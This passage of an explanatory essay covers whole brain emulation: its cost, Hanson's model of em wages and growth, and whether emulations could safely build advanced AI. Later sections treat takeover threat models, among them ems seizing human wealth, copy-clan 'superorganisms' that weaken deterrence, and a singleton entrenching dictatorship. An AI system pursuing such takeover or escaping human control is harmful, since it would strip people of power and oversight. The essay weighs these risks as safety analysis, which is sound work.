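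Time is a more serious limit on testing, because an edit could seem harmless for a month but change Nadia's personality over five years. To detect that in one month, the firm would have to run the test copies 60 times faster than normal, if the hardware allowed it. Testing a thousand edits for a month at normal speed, with one copy for each edit, would cost $73 billion at today's prices. Each copy that failed a test might be a person whom the firm had made confused or miserable. Nadia could agree to the tests in advance, but a copy living with a bad edit might no longer agree.

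Many of the larger advantages on Sotala's list, such as removing biases, sharing a single skill and designing new mental modules, depend on better editing than this. One speculative module is a sense for code that would recognise two differently written programs as the same, much as we recognise blue under different lighting. Until someone can separate Nadia's eye for a weak joint from the rest of her, the firm can't give that skill to a colleague and can only copy all of her.

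### How trained AI systems compare

AI companies already train a model once and copy it to many servers. Each conversation starts from the same trained weights and normally leaves them unchanged, so it resembles a spur, although the company may save notes from it or use it in later training. Storing Nadia as a file therefore allows operations that are already routine for AI systems. Emulations differ from those systems mainly in the cost of running copies and in what the builders can change.

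| | Emulated engineer | Trained AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the file | 4 petabytes | 2 terabytes for a trillion weights at two bytes each |
| Time to send it at 100 gigabytes a second | 11 hours | 20 seconds |
| Running many copies at once | Each needs its own synapses, which change as it works | Many conversations can share one set of weights |
| What builders understand | How neurons affect each other, but not how her thinking arises | The architecture and training method, but only a little of what individual weights do |
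| Usual way to improve it | Teaching, which takes as long as it takes her to learn | More training |
| Rest and company | Needs both | Needs neither |

Emulations also have an efficiency disadvantage. Sotala points out that an emulation has to reproduce every relevant detail of a brain, while AI designers can use any method that works.

In 2012 Sotala expected AI to have an advantage in structure too, because engineers could design it to be easy to understand, and it might even read its own design documents. Hanson similarly told Horgan that programmers can write a program's desires explicitly, while ems inherit theirs from evolution's "spaghetti code". Neither description of AI fits today's trained networks very well, because their behaviour comes largely from training and engineers can't read most of it in the weights. AI is still easier to change than an em, because engineers can keep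 training a network towards better answers without knowing what each weight does.

Something similar might eventually work on Nadia. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer brain-simulation software supports automatic differentiation, which calculates how a small change in each number would affect a result. AI training uses this technique to decide how to adjust the weights. Adjusting Nadia's synapses this way might improve her answers to engineering questions, but it could also alter whatever else those synapses do. After enough of this training, she might no longer be an emulation of the woman the firm scanned.

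Her need for company also complicates copying. If Nadia and a close friend are copied different numbers of times, it isn't clear which copies are friends with which. Hanson's solution is to copy whole teams, including friends and partners, and then end or retire them together. That preserves their relationships, but a team of 100 would take 46 days to send over Nadia's link and would need five million chips to run.

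### Is the copy still Nadia?

Philosophers disagree about whether Nadia survives as her emulation. On the *psychological* view, which goes back to John Locke, a person continues wherever their memories and character continue in the right way. An accurate emulation would then be Nadia, at least while there is only one. If the firm runs two, each has an equal claim to be her, but they can't both be the same person as the original without being the same person as each other. Some philosophers conclude that she survives as neither. Derek Parfit argued that whether she survives hardly matters, because people should care about the continuity of memory and character instead, and she has that with both copies.

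On the *bodily* view, Nadia is a particular living organism, or at least a particular brain, so she died when the technicians cut that brain into slices. The emulation is a new person who remembers someone else's life. People who think a person is a soul would say she survived only if her soul went with the emulation, and no test of the emulation could show whether it did.

The cooled patients in *Killed by Bad Philosophy* are good evidence that a person can survive an interruption in brain activity, and so that pausing Nadia doesn't kill her. They are weaker evidence that a person survives being copied, because each patient wakes up with the same brain. *Your transhuman copy is of questionable value to your meat*, a forum post, argues that copying does nothing for the original. In its example, somebody saves a backup and then dies in an accident while rafting on lava. The post's view implies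 that the backup may comfort the rafter's friends but doesn't save the rafter.

Most of the economics in this section doesn't depend on whether Nadia's copies are the same person as her or whether they are conscious. Either way, copying her spreads the cost of her training across the copies, and a spur needs a third as much computing per hour of work. Hanson sets both questions aside for this reason.

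Whether each spur is a separate person matters more for what people owe the copies. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider how mass production could give digital minds very strong claims to resources. If every spur is a separate person, the plumber's employer creates 999 short-lived people a day, each with a possible claim to go on living.

Identity affects the economics mainly through what people believe about it. Someone who holds the bodily view is unlikely to volunteer for a destructive scan while healthy, and a spur who expects to die at the end of the workday may stop working early. But an employer needs only enough volunteers who believe they will survive or don't mind ending. A repair would cost the same even if those who expected to survive were wrong.

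## Robin Hanson's economy of emulated workers

If every firm could copy emulated workers for almost any job, the number of workers would no longer depend on how many people were born, and wages and economic growth would change everywhere. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has studied this possibility for more than thirty years. He set out the argument in an essay in 1994, turned part of it into a mathematical model in 2001, and described the resulting society in his book *The Age of Em* in 2016. Nobody can test this scenario until cheap emulations exist.

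### Labour that a factory can make

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) assumed that designing a human-level AI is harder than copying a brain. People would therefore still have valuable skills when the first uploads arrived, and investors could make a lot of money by paying for more uploads.

Hanson's example is an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't much mind whether more people like her exist. When somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, she might agree if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. The copy could even start out in debt and repay the cost of its hardware from a lawyer's wage. She has the same reason to agree to each further copy, until wages fall to the lowest level she would accept for a copy. Other lawyers can't protect their wages by refusing to copy themselves, because a few willing lawyers can supply the whole market. Hanson adds in a footnote that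 there must be enough willing lawyers to prevent a conspiracy to keep wages high.

Economists care about how the supply of something responds to its price. When trucks are profitable, manufacturers build more of them, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of making one. Higher pay may draw more students into engineering, but producing an extra adult engineer takes at least about two decades. An emulation does an engineer's work, but its supply grows the way the supply of trucks does, so to an economist it is a robot. The subtitle of *The Age of Em*, *Work, Love and Life when Robots Rule the Earth*, uses "robots" in this sense.

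### The growth model

Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, announced the first version of a formal model that covers "uploads or AIs" alike. The finished version, Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, adapts a standard equation for an economy's output:

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

Here *Y* is output, *A* is the general level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is computers, and *K* is all other capital, including factories and education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. With α = 0.25, for example, 1 per cent more labour raises output by about 0.25 per cent.

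Machines can affect workers in two ways. A machine complements a worker if it makes her work more valuable, as a spreadsheet does for an accountant who then has more time to advise clients. It substitutes for her if it can do the whole job. Hanson's example is the horse, which was useful for pulling carriages until cars replaced it. In the equation, ordinary computers *M* complement labour. Machines that can replace people are part of labour itself, so L = H + U, where *H* is human workers and *U* is machine workers. A second equation shows how the economy spends its output:

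Y = C + K′ + P(M′ + U′)

*C* is consumption, and K′, M′ and U′ are the rates at which the economy adds other capital, computers and machine workers. *P* is the price of computer hardware. Machine workers count as labour in the first equation and as something to buy in the second.

While they cost too much to be worth building, output grows at the rate

g = (a + αh + γp) ÷ (1 − β − γ)

where *a* is the growth rate of general technology, *h* is the growth rate of the human population, and *p* is the rate at which computer prices fall. Once they are worth building, the rate becomes

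g = (a + (α + γ)p) ÷ (1 − α − β − γ)

Hanson chose values that he considered conservative: α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, technology growing by 1 per cent a year and population by 1.5 per cent. Computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 35 per cent a year. These give

before: (1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 35%) ÷ 0.48 ≈ 4.3%

after: (1% + 0.27 × 35%) ÷ 0.23 ≈ 45%

In Hanson's model, emulated workers cut the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 18 months. Part of the reason is that the supply of labour used to depend on population growth of 1.5 per cent and now depends on computer prices, which fall by 35 per cent. The divisor in the growth formula also shrinks from 0.48 to 0.23, because extra output can now buy workers as well as machines, and those workers produce more output in turn.

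Falling prices account for most of the jump. If computer prices stayed constant, the second formula would give 1% ÷ 0.23, or 4.3 per cent, the same as before machine workers. In this model, then, growth rises sharply only if the manufactured workers keep getting cheaper. Hanson's assumption about prices has held up fairly well. Leading supercomputers have improved tenfold every 6.5 years since 2008, which is equivalent to halving the cost about every two years. But emulations depend heavily on memory, and the speed at which chips can read it has improved only about 1.6-fold every two years. If the cost of running an emulation fell at that rate, growth would be about 32 per cent.

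Machines would take over some jobs before others. Another version of the model includes many jobs, and people have a bigger advantage over machines in some than in others. Each job complements the rest, so as machines take over the jobs where that advantage is smallest, people in the remaining jobs become more productive and their wages rise. Wages fall only later, when few such jobs remain. Decades of rising pay alongside computers are therefore consistent with the model, though they don't show that wages will eventually fall.

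The second phase could come quickly. Suppose that people's advantage over machines is three times as large in a job three-quarters of the way up the range as in one a quarter of the way up. If output per person grew by 22 per cent a year, machines would go from doing a quarter of jobs to three-quarters in about four years, and human wages would fall by about a fifth.

Hanson also tried letting technology improve with experience, so that faster production leads to faster progress. In this version, lowering labour's share from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates without limit. Machines would need to take over only about 4 per cent of human work to reach that point. A model so sensitive to labour's share is not much use for forecasting, and Hanson kept to the simpler version to be cautious.

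### Why wages fall to the cost of a copy

In a competitive market, a firm hires workers until the last one adds just enough output to cover the wage. If it can also buy machine workers, it keeps buying them until the last one adds just enough to cover the cost of owning it. That cost is the interest on the purchase price plus the value the machine loses as newer ones get cheaper:

wage = (interest rate + rate of price fall) × price

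Suppose that a machine worker costs $100,000, the interest rate is 15 per cent and prices fall by 35 per cent a year. The wage is then $50,000 a year. Two years later the same machine costs $50,000 and the wage is $25,000. A person who does exactly the same work can't charge more. (Hanson's model leaves out electricity and repairs, which would put a floor under the wage.)

The number of machine workers grows at 45 + 35 = 80 per cent a year and doubles about every ten months. Because output doubles only every 18 months, output per worker falls. Hanson compares this to Thomas Malthus's theory that population growth keeps most people near subsistence.

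When a reader asked Hanson why he had assumed the machines were slaves, he replied in 1998 that he hadn't, and that his results were the same either way. An owned emulation's wages go to its owner, while a free emulation uses its wages to repay the loan that paid for its hardware. In both cases, investors keep funding new copies as long as the wage more than covers the cost.

This result is more secure for owned emulations than for free ones. Owners will rent out their emulations at any wage that covers the cost, so competition pushes wages down to that cost. Wages for free emulations also depend on what they will accept. In the 1994 essay, Hanson distinguishes a subsistence limit, below which a copy can't cover its costs, from a values limit, at which no capable upload considers another copy's life worth living. If wages reach the values limit first, they stop falling there. He expects this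 limit to fall because uploads who are willing to work for less make more copies and soon make up most of the population. Lenders would speed this up by looking for such people.

Free emulations could also keep wages up by limiting their numbers. Hanson suggests that all the copies of one person might agree on how many copies to make, so they could charge enough to recover the cost of their training, as software companies do with development costs. That would work until somebody trained a rival. Laws restricting copying would work for longer if every country enforced them.

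### What an emulated hour would cost

At $2 per chip-hour, an emulation that fits on 20,000 H100 chips costs $40,000 an hour. To compete with a person who earns $40 an hour, it would have to become a thousand times cheaper. If prices halve every two years, that takes ten halvings, or 20 years.

| Chips per emulation | Cost of an hour | Fall needed to reach $40 | Years, at one halving every two years |
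|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $20,000 | 500-fold | 18 |
| 20,000 | $40,000 | 1,000-fold | 20 |
| 40,000 | $80,000 | 2,000-fold | 22 |
| 50,000 | $100,000 | 2,500-fold | 23 |

The number of chips makes little difference to the date. The price trend matters far more. If the price halved only every four years, each figure in the last column would double. Paying for 16 hours of rest after each eight-hour shift would add about three years.

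Even if the chips were free, the emulation could not compete at $40 an hour, because the 14 megawatts that 20,000 H100s draw would cost $1,400 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Its energy use would have to fall at least 35-fold.

After emulations reached $40 an hour, the price would continue to fall. If it kept halving every two years, it would be $1.25 an hour ten years later, and few people could live on that wage.

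How suddenly emulations spread would also depend on when scanning and neuroscience are ready. If they were ready now, emulations would start out as an expensive curiosity and spread slowly from the best-paid jobs downwards. If the first emulation arrived in 2064, the median date in Sandberg's model, and prices had halved every two years until then, running it for an hour would cost about eight cents from the start. Hanson argued in 1994 that delaying uploads would make their arrival more abrupt. This depends on prices continuing to fall, a trend that may well flatten out before 2064.

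### The world of *The Age of Em*

The book's working estimate is that the em economy doubles every month, a 4,096-fold increase in a year. Hanson bases this partly on how fast industry could copy itself. Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), quotes his estimate that today's machine shops and factories take one to three months to make machines comparable to the ones they contain. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib, quotes Hanson's estimate that some 3D printers can print half their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in about five weeks. Hanson's third argument is that farming societies grew much faster than foragers had, and industrial ones much faster again, so another jump of similar size would give a doubling time of between a week and a month.

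Hanson expects ems to typically run at about 1,000 times human speed, though not all of them from the start. In his 1994 essay, he argues that early uploads would gain little from running that fast because their colleagues and the machines they managed would be slow. As uploads did more of the work, whole communities could adopt a faster standard speed. At 1,000 times human speed, a one-hour flight would feel like 40 days, so Hanson expects ems to crowd into a few very dense cities and rarely travel between them. The whole era might last a year or two by the calendar but thousands of years for the ems.

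Most ems would descend from very few people. In 1994 Hanson suggested that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job. Early uploads would have more experience and a proven record. If scanning were expensive and copying cheap, an employer would have little reason to scan someone new who was only slightly better. He thought copies might do less well in creative trades, where variety matters, but a standard worker with a known reputation would be an advantage in fields like contract law. In the book, each copy clan is "a natural candidate unit" for finance, legal liability and political representation.

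Ordinary people would earn little or nothing from work, but they would own most of the capital at first. If the economy doubled every month and their investments kept pace, $10,000 would become about $41 million in a year. People with no savings could not support themselves this way or by working. In his 1994 essay, Hanson therefore advises readers to diversify their assets and look for ways to sell shares in their future wages. He also suggests taxing uploads to compensate the losers, though he notes that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

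### Could an economy double every month?

Caplan calls this Hanson's "single craziest claim". He writes that he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate, because zoning laws, natural resources, good locations and ordinary mishaps would slow growth. If ems were bad at any essential task, humans would have to do it at human speed. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, a shorter assessment on Bet On It, he says the economy will never double even in a year.

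The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones make this objection more generally, arguing that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. Hanson's equation favors growth because it lets plenty of one input make up for a shortage of another at a steady rate. If building permits or copper were strictly necessary, a thousand times as many workers would add little once those ran out.

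The estimates for machine shops and printers don't address this, because ems run on advanced computer chips, which a workshop that can copy its own lathes can't make. When a reader asked what ems would produce, Hanson listed computers, energy, cooling, structures and communication, so chips are central to the growth he predicts. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a forum post, disputes his argument from history on the grounds that we can't predict the next growth rate from past ones without an explanation of what causes the jumps. In an earlier forecast, cited in the 2001 paper, Hanson used the same kind of data to predict that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. That has not happened, though he warned at the time that the uncertainty was large.

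The need for slow human workers, the bottleneck that worries Caplan least, would perhaps disappear first. A good emulation can do any mental task that the original person could, so unlike today's AI it would leave few gaps for humans to fill. That makes a large jump in growth plausible if ems ever become cheap, and the 2001 model supports it with fairly ordinary assumptions. The case for the economy doubling monthly is much weaker. Hanson has since given a looser figure, in a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*. He expects a transition lasting about a decade, sometime in the next few centuries, after which the economy may double "every few months or faster."

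### Docile workers and the philosophy of mind

Hanson says he leaves aside in his book whether ems are conscious. Caplan replies that Hanson implicitly assumes they are as human as anyone else. As evidence, he notes that Hanson calls ems our descendants and, by Caplan's estimate, spends about 2 per cent of the book on biological humans. One of Caplan's readers answered that Hanson is a materialist and may reasonably start from that view.

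Whether the scenario is good or bad depends almost entirely on whether ems are conscious, though the wage and growth calculations don't. If ems feel nothing, the result is a world of rich humans served by machines. If they are conscious, nearly everyone alive is a hard-working em on a subsistence wage. Hanson thinks such lives would still be worth living, since ems need never suffer hunger, illness or dirt, and would have excellent entertainment in their time off.

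Caplan uses Hanson's own reasoning to argue that ems would be docile. If employers copy only a tiny, hand-picked group, they will pick the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Descriptions of how ems fall in love or worship would then be close to the opposite of the truth. Hanson's 1994 argument about selection supports this objection, since it predicts that the most willing workers will take over. But employers wouldn't necessarily want only obedience, because a negotiator or a research director who never disagreed with anyone would be bad at the job.

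Caplan also asks why owners wouldn't motivate ems with pain. Hanson had argued that employers in advanced industries rarely use pain, so it probably doesn't work well. Caplan answers that free workers would leave an employer who did this, and points out that Stalin's nuclear scientists worked under threat of execution and built the bomb. This is a good reply for ems who can't leave, and it shows that being owned rather than free matters a great deal to an em, even if the wage is the same.

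In his review, Alexander expects employers to alter ems as well as select them, starting with the equivalent of stimulant drugs, which would have no bodily side effects because an em has no body. Later, an employer might control the parts of the brain that produce pleasure. Hanson expects little slavery because free workers are more productive and cheap to hire, but Alexander thinks a worker whose boss controls her sense of reward would be worse off than a slave. He goes on to imagine an economy of companies that trade with one another and grow without benefiting anybody.

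If Alexander is right, Hanson's method stops working. Hanson says in an interview, Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, that he chose ems because we know so much about human brains and habits, which makes ems easier to predict than other kinds of AI. Each alteration to an em makes that knowledge less relevant. Hanson accepted in 1994 that the upload era would end once people could substantially modify minds, so he and Alexander mostly disagree about when that will happen. Imitating a drug requires far less understanding than redesigning a mind, which suggests that at least the first of Alexander's alterations could come early.

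For the humans, Caplan has another worry. Hanson hopes that ems will respect human property because they rely on the same laws and will want protection for their own retired ems. But if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human wealth, and 100 generations passed in one calendar year, the chance of it happening within that year would be

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39 per cent

The calculation assumes that each generation faces an independent risk. If the risk depends mainly on how the institutions are set up at the start, most of it would come early. Caplan himself doubts that it would happen, since he expects ems to be docile.

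### Doubts about subsistence wages

A subsistence wage for an em covers the rent on its hardware plus whatever else it needs to keep working well. Hanson points out that nearly all humans lived at subsistence until a few hundred years ago. Caplan thinks this wouldn't reassure a parent whose child was about to live that way. He is criticizing how Hanson presents the prediction, not the prediction itself.

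A more serious doubt concerns human wages. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Human life in a post-AGI world*, argues against expecting mass unemployment after human-level AI, partly because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialise in what it does relatively well. This means people could find something to sell, but it doesn't determine the price. If an em can do an hour of work for $1.25, a person can still get hired to do the same work, but only at $1.25 an hour.

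Cowen's other reason, that many jobs will still need humans, is stronger. Hanson allowed for this in 2001, when he suggested that rich owners of capital might pay extra for service by a real person. If such jobs kept a 0.05 share of income, compared with 0.25 for all labour before, the economy would double every 27 months instead of every 18. Human wages would first fall by 80 per cent, but would then grow with output per person, at about 30 per cent a year, and return to their old level in five to six years. Hanson's prediction that people will be unable to earn a living therefore depends on customers insisting on a human for almost no work. Ems would not benefit from this demand for humans unless customers accepted them as human.

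### If trained AI gets the jobs first

Hanson's original argument depended on emulations arriving before human-level AI. In the book, he supports this with informal estimates from AI researchers, who told him that their fields had come 5 to 10 per cent of the way in 20 years. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Alexander objects that Hanson set aside formal surveys giving much earlier dates, and that he doesn't appear to have asked a single neuroscientist about emulation. He adds that inventors usually build something new before they can copy biology. For example, cars don't have muscles, and the Wright brothers' plane didn't flap its wings. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that Alexander had accepted nearly all of the main analysis and disagreed only on side topics, such as how likely the scenario is.

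That side topic now matters more than the rest. Trained AI systems do paid work, while nobody has faithfully emulated a worm. AI could still stall before it reaches human level, so Hanson could still be right about which will come first, human-level AI or emulations. But the evidence since 2016 has favoured Alexander.

Hanson has adjusted his view without giving it up. In a 2023 talk, *What if Cheap Emulations?*, he suggested that the age of ems could begin in the next century, after a transition of less than ten years. In 2026 he gave a talk called *The Age of Em* at an event in Puerto Rico run by the Foresight Institute, a technology organisation. In the Info-Tech interview, about ten years after the book came out, he says he now fears, and perhaps expects, that the scenario will take longer than he had hoped. He concedes that ems aren't obviously the first kind of AI we will get, but still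 sees a "substantial chance" that they will be the first at human level. He thinks a scenario needs at least a 1 per cent chance of happening to be worth a book, and that this one meets that minimum.

In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that ems would still be useful even if other AI comes first. Old technologies often survive alongside new ones when the jobs vary a lot. For example, people still walk, and builders still use wood. Humans are losing jobs to computers partly because their minds run on biological hardware that doesn't improve. Ems would run on the same hardware as other software, so they could take back many of those jobs. Hanson also thinks that brains are better integrated than ordinary software, which is built from separate modules and decays faster as programmers modify it.

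On this basis he put the chance that the book would be a useful guide at 80 per cent, up from at least 5 per cent, or 10 per cent in the wording Alexander quotes. However, the claim he offers to bet on applies only once ems are as cheap as a typical human worker, and he doesn't say what share of world income they would have to earn.

The argument assumes that AI improves by slowly accumulating many specialised tools. Hanson considered it "pretty crazy" to expect one team to discover a few insights that let a single system do most mental work. Progress hasn't come from one team or one sudden discovery, which supports him. But large language models handle a wide range of tasks with one set of weights, which is much closer to a general replacement than the collection of tools he had in mind.

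Sharing hardware also helps ems less than Hanson suggests. If a trained system can do an hour of engineering for $4 of computing, an emulation has to match that price. But cheaper chips reduce both prices by about the same factor, so ems can catch up only by needing fewer chips for each hour of work or by doing the work better. They start far behind, because an emulation's file is about 2,000 times as large as a trained system's and one set of synapses can't be shared among many jobs. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* concludes that emulations, even simplified ones, are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI for mental work.

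This weakens the growth model less than it weakens the book, because *U* can stand for any machine that replaces a worker. If trained AI becomes able to do almost every job, wages fall towards its running cost by the same reasoning. The argument is also simpler, because nobody needs to find a volunteer or repay a loan. Cowen expects a much smaller effect. According to a summary of one of his keynotes in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), human bottlenecks will limit AI to raising growth from about 2 per cent to about 2.5. Hanson's model also predicts similarly modest growth while machines do only a small share of jobs, so slow growth in the next few years wouldn't show which of them is right.

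Hanson's copy clans, retired ems and cities of people who remember being human would matter only if somebody wanted emulations for a reason other than price. For example, a customer might want a particular person's judgement, or might trust a mind copied from a human more than one produced by training.

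## Are emulations safer than other machine minds?

Some researchers have hoped that people could trust emulations to design an AI more capable than any human, which is an especially dangerous job. The best-known proposal comes from Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman, who worked on it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies how to make advanced AI safe. Salamon presents their joint work in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI). Nobody has an emulation to test the proposal on, so the case for it rests entirely on argument.

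### Emulated safety researchers

Salamon starts from the difficulty of choosing an AI's goals. An intelligent system changes the world to suit its goals, and a more intelligent one can change more of it. Most large-scale changes would kill us, so designers would have to find one of the few sets of goals that would leave people alive. Copying a brain avoids this step because it also copies the person's goals.

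Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, adds ways to select and test the people. Put together, the plan goes roughly like this:

1. Choose people with good judgement and trustworthy motives, and emulate them.
2. Test copies of them in staged situations, give them narrow roles, and restart them from a saved state before they change much.
3. Run many copies at high speed.
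4. Have them work out how to build a safe AI before anyone else builds an unsafe one.

AI projects racing each other have a reason to neglect safety, but fast emulations would give the leading project time to be careful. The United States built an atomic bomb four years before any other country. Salamon points out that a project with the same lead, and with emulations running at a thousand times human speed, would have 4,000 years to design its safety measures. On the hardware described earlier, emulations could run at perhaps five times human speed, which would give the project 20 years instead.

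To emulated researchers running at a thousand times human speed, a month-long AI training run would seem to last 83 years. Salamon counts this as an advantage because emulations would speed up whenever computers did, so the AI programs they were studying would never seem to get faster and would be easier to keep track of. But much of today's safety research consists of experiments on trained systems. The emulated team would have 4,000 years for theory and only four years' worth of large training runs.

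Salamon doesn't expect a world of emulations to last. If human researchers can design human-level AI, emulated researchers can do it sooner, so the period ends either with AI or with a permanent halt to the research. She lists four outcomes that would last: human extinction, totalitarianism, rapid growth in AI's intelligence that people control, and rapid growth that they don't. She thinks going through emulation probably improves the odds of a good outcome. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon reports that the vast majority of workshop participants in an informal poll at the 2009 Singularity Summit agreed that emulation would be a safer route. The participants weren't a random sample, and they voted long before anyone could compare emulations with today's trained AI.

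### Would the emulations stay trustworthy?

Salamon and Shulman give three main reasons to trust an emulation more than a designed mind. The emulation would have human motives. Its psychology would be familiar, so people could choose candidates and design suitable institutions in advance. It would also start out as a particular person with a known history.

All of this assumes an accurate copy. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom objects that an emulation might have to be more faithful to inherit someone's values than to do economically useful work. Slightly wrong update rules could also change the person's temperament over time. The 2026 memo cited earlier for its chip estimate warns that uploading someone could produce a person who is effectively drunk or insane.

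Copying a person keeps their motives the same but gives the person far more power. Someone who has always treated a few colleagues fairly might not act fairly with a million copies and a chance to run the world. Bostrom adds that humans often aren't very nice, so human nature may not be a good template. Copies of one person share the same blind spots, so emulating several people with different views would provide better checks.

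Copying also makes emulations easier to test. Testers can put the same saved state through thousands of staged temptations, and no copy remembers the earlier ones. But AI developers can already do this with a trained system. The memo's author argues that developers can also see more of what happens inside a language model, and will have tested it far more. The first advantage may be smaller than it sounds, since engineers can't read most of what the weights do. The emulated person does have decades of behaviour outside a laboratory, but only with ordinary human power.

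Emulations running at high speed would gain a lot of experience that the people the project originally chose never had. Four thousand years is about 50 lifetimes, and nobody knows what that would do to a person's loyalties. Restarting the researchers every few weeks would keep their motives close to the original, but they would forget their work, so the project would have to give up some stability or some progress.

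Editing emulations is riskier still. Salamon suggests that emulations might improve their own thinking by altering their brains, but warns that edited brains could quickly become inhuman. Psychologists would then know little about the minds they were trying to predict. Wiley (2019) reports in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* that Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and two organisations concerned with such risks, also worried at a 2019 workshop about an "uncanny valley" of highly capable emulations that aren't quite human. Tallinn suggested that giving up part of their humanity might bring some other advantage.

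If it did, competition would favour the altered minds. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) explores futures in which evolution keeps producing complex, intelligent forms of organisation but gradually eliminates what makes them valuable. Shulman gives happiness, consciousness and humour as examples of what might be lost. A single project could protect its researchers from this by never making them compete, but it couldn't protect emulations that others were selling on an open market.

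The reasons to trust emulations are therefore strongest for a few unedited people who run for a short time, and would be close to their weakest for millions of copies doing 4,000 years of research.

### Copies that act for their clan

In his 2010 paper, Shulman expects competition between copy clans to favour *superorganisms*, groups of related emulations whose members are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He compares them to many-celled animals and colonies of social insects.

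The members wouldn't need to share a view of personal identity. Some, like the spurs described earlier, might regard deletion as little more than lost memories. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a teletransporter that destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. Other emulations might expect to die and accept it, as soldiers sometimes do for their country. Shulman suggests that such a soldier might be willing to die a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects.

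Even a selfish person could found a group like this. Suppose Alice cares only about her own future selves and is about to split into two copies, Beth and Carol. She cares about both equally, so she wants Beth and Carol to care about each other as much as about themselves. This gives Alice a reason to train that attitude into her copies, and her descendants end up less selfish than she was.

A superorganism would have large advantages at work, because its members wouldn't object to being spurs or to being deleted after a failed experiment. Shulman thinks that using a fresh copy for every short task might increase output several times over on jobs that take less than an hour. If wages barely covered the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let the superorganism outbid everyone else for computers, and emulations who wanted to stay alive could no longer afford the hardware they run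 on.

Shared aims would also let a clan profit from its discoveries. If somebody invents a way to make emulations more productive, unlimited copying soon drives wages back down, leaving the inventor with little. Ordinary firms would need patents and courts to prevent this, and people would be strongly tempted to make illegal copies. A superorganism could avoid the problem by limiting how many copies it makes of itself.

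The effect on war could be worse. Shulman imagines two powers that could each destroy the other with a first strike but would lose 90 per cent of their own population in the retaliation. People who care about their own lives would face a 90 per cent chance of death. A superorganism could treat the loss as a temporary shortage of copies and replace them using the hardware it had captured. Nuclear deterrence works partly by threatening people's lives, so it would be weaker against such an opponent. The example assumes that the files survive, along with enough industry to build new computers.

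The same loyalty could make treaties easier to enforce. Two hostile states could form inspection teams with copies from each side's clan and run them inside a program whose code both states could read. The inspectors would look for violations everywhere, but they could send only short public messages, so that they couldn't smuggle out secrets. They would also return regularly to a saved state and forget whatever else they had seen. A state could then let them in without revealing its military plans.

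More states could join until the arrangement became a *singleton*, Bostrom's term for a single authority that can prevent any challenge to itself. Shulman points out that it could assign a loyal copy to watch each of the other residents. It could prevent anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, or defend a liberal constitution. It could also make a dictatorship permanent, since police and soldiers restored from the same file would never change their minds. Superorganisms therefore reduce the danger of unrestrained competition but increase the danger of a lasting takeover by somebody with bad values. Shulman advises shaping the character of the earliest emulations with great care.

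Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that coordination depends on much more than shared values, so even people who want exactly the same thing can coordinate badly. Teams and firms enforce much more loyalty than nations do, which suggests that shared values are hard to maintain on a large scale. Constantly restoring all the copies from one file would also hold back innovation, because they would lose what they had learned in their separate jobs. The copy that is best on average might be much worse at each job than a specialist.

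Hanson thinks contracts and property rights could supply most of the same gains. A contract made before an em exists can set its starting resources and require it to end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. He accepts that workers copied from the same trained em would coordinate a bit better than strangers, but sees no reason for this advantage to extend across a civilisation. This is a good answer to Shulman's argument about productivity, but it is less convincing for war, because an em who wants to live has a strong reason to break a contract that requires it to accept a nuclear attack.

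*Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman, 2010) applies the argument to any intelligent software that people can copy easily, not just emulations. Copies of a trained AI start with identical weights and might have no fear of deletion to overcome. If superorganisms are a serious danger, trained AI could well produce them more easily than emulations would.

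### Two transitions instead of one

If emulations arrive first, more advanced AI will probably follow, so people will have to survive two dangerous transitions. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers whether emulations would make the transition to AI safe enough to justify their own risks.

Emulations might help in several ways. A new AI would have less of an advantage over a society that already contained many fast minds. Emulations with enhanced intelligence would be closer to an AI in ability, which may make it easier to control. The group that led in emulation might also have a longer lead over its rivals, and so could develop AI with less interference. Bostrom concludes that emulation probably reduces the risk from the first transition, but that the total risk is unclear once the second is added.

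Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if AI arrives directly, *q* the chance during the change to emulations, and *r* the chance when AI follows them. Emulations make the whole path safer only if

1 − (1 − q)(1 − r) < p

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *p* is 20 per cent and *q* is 5 per cent. Then *r* must be below about 16 per cent, so emulations would have to remove at least a fifth of the danger from AI just to make up for their own.

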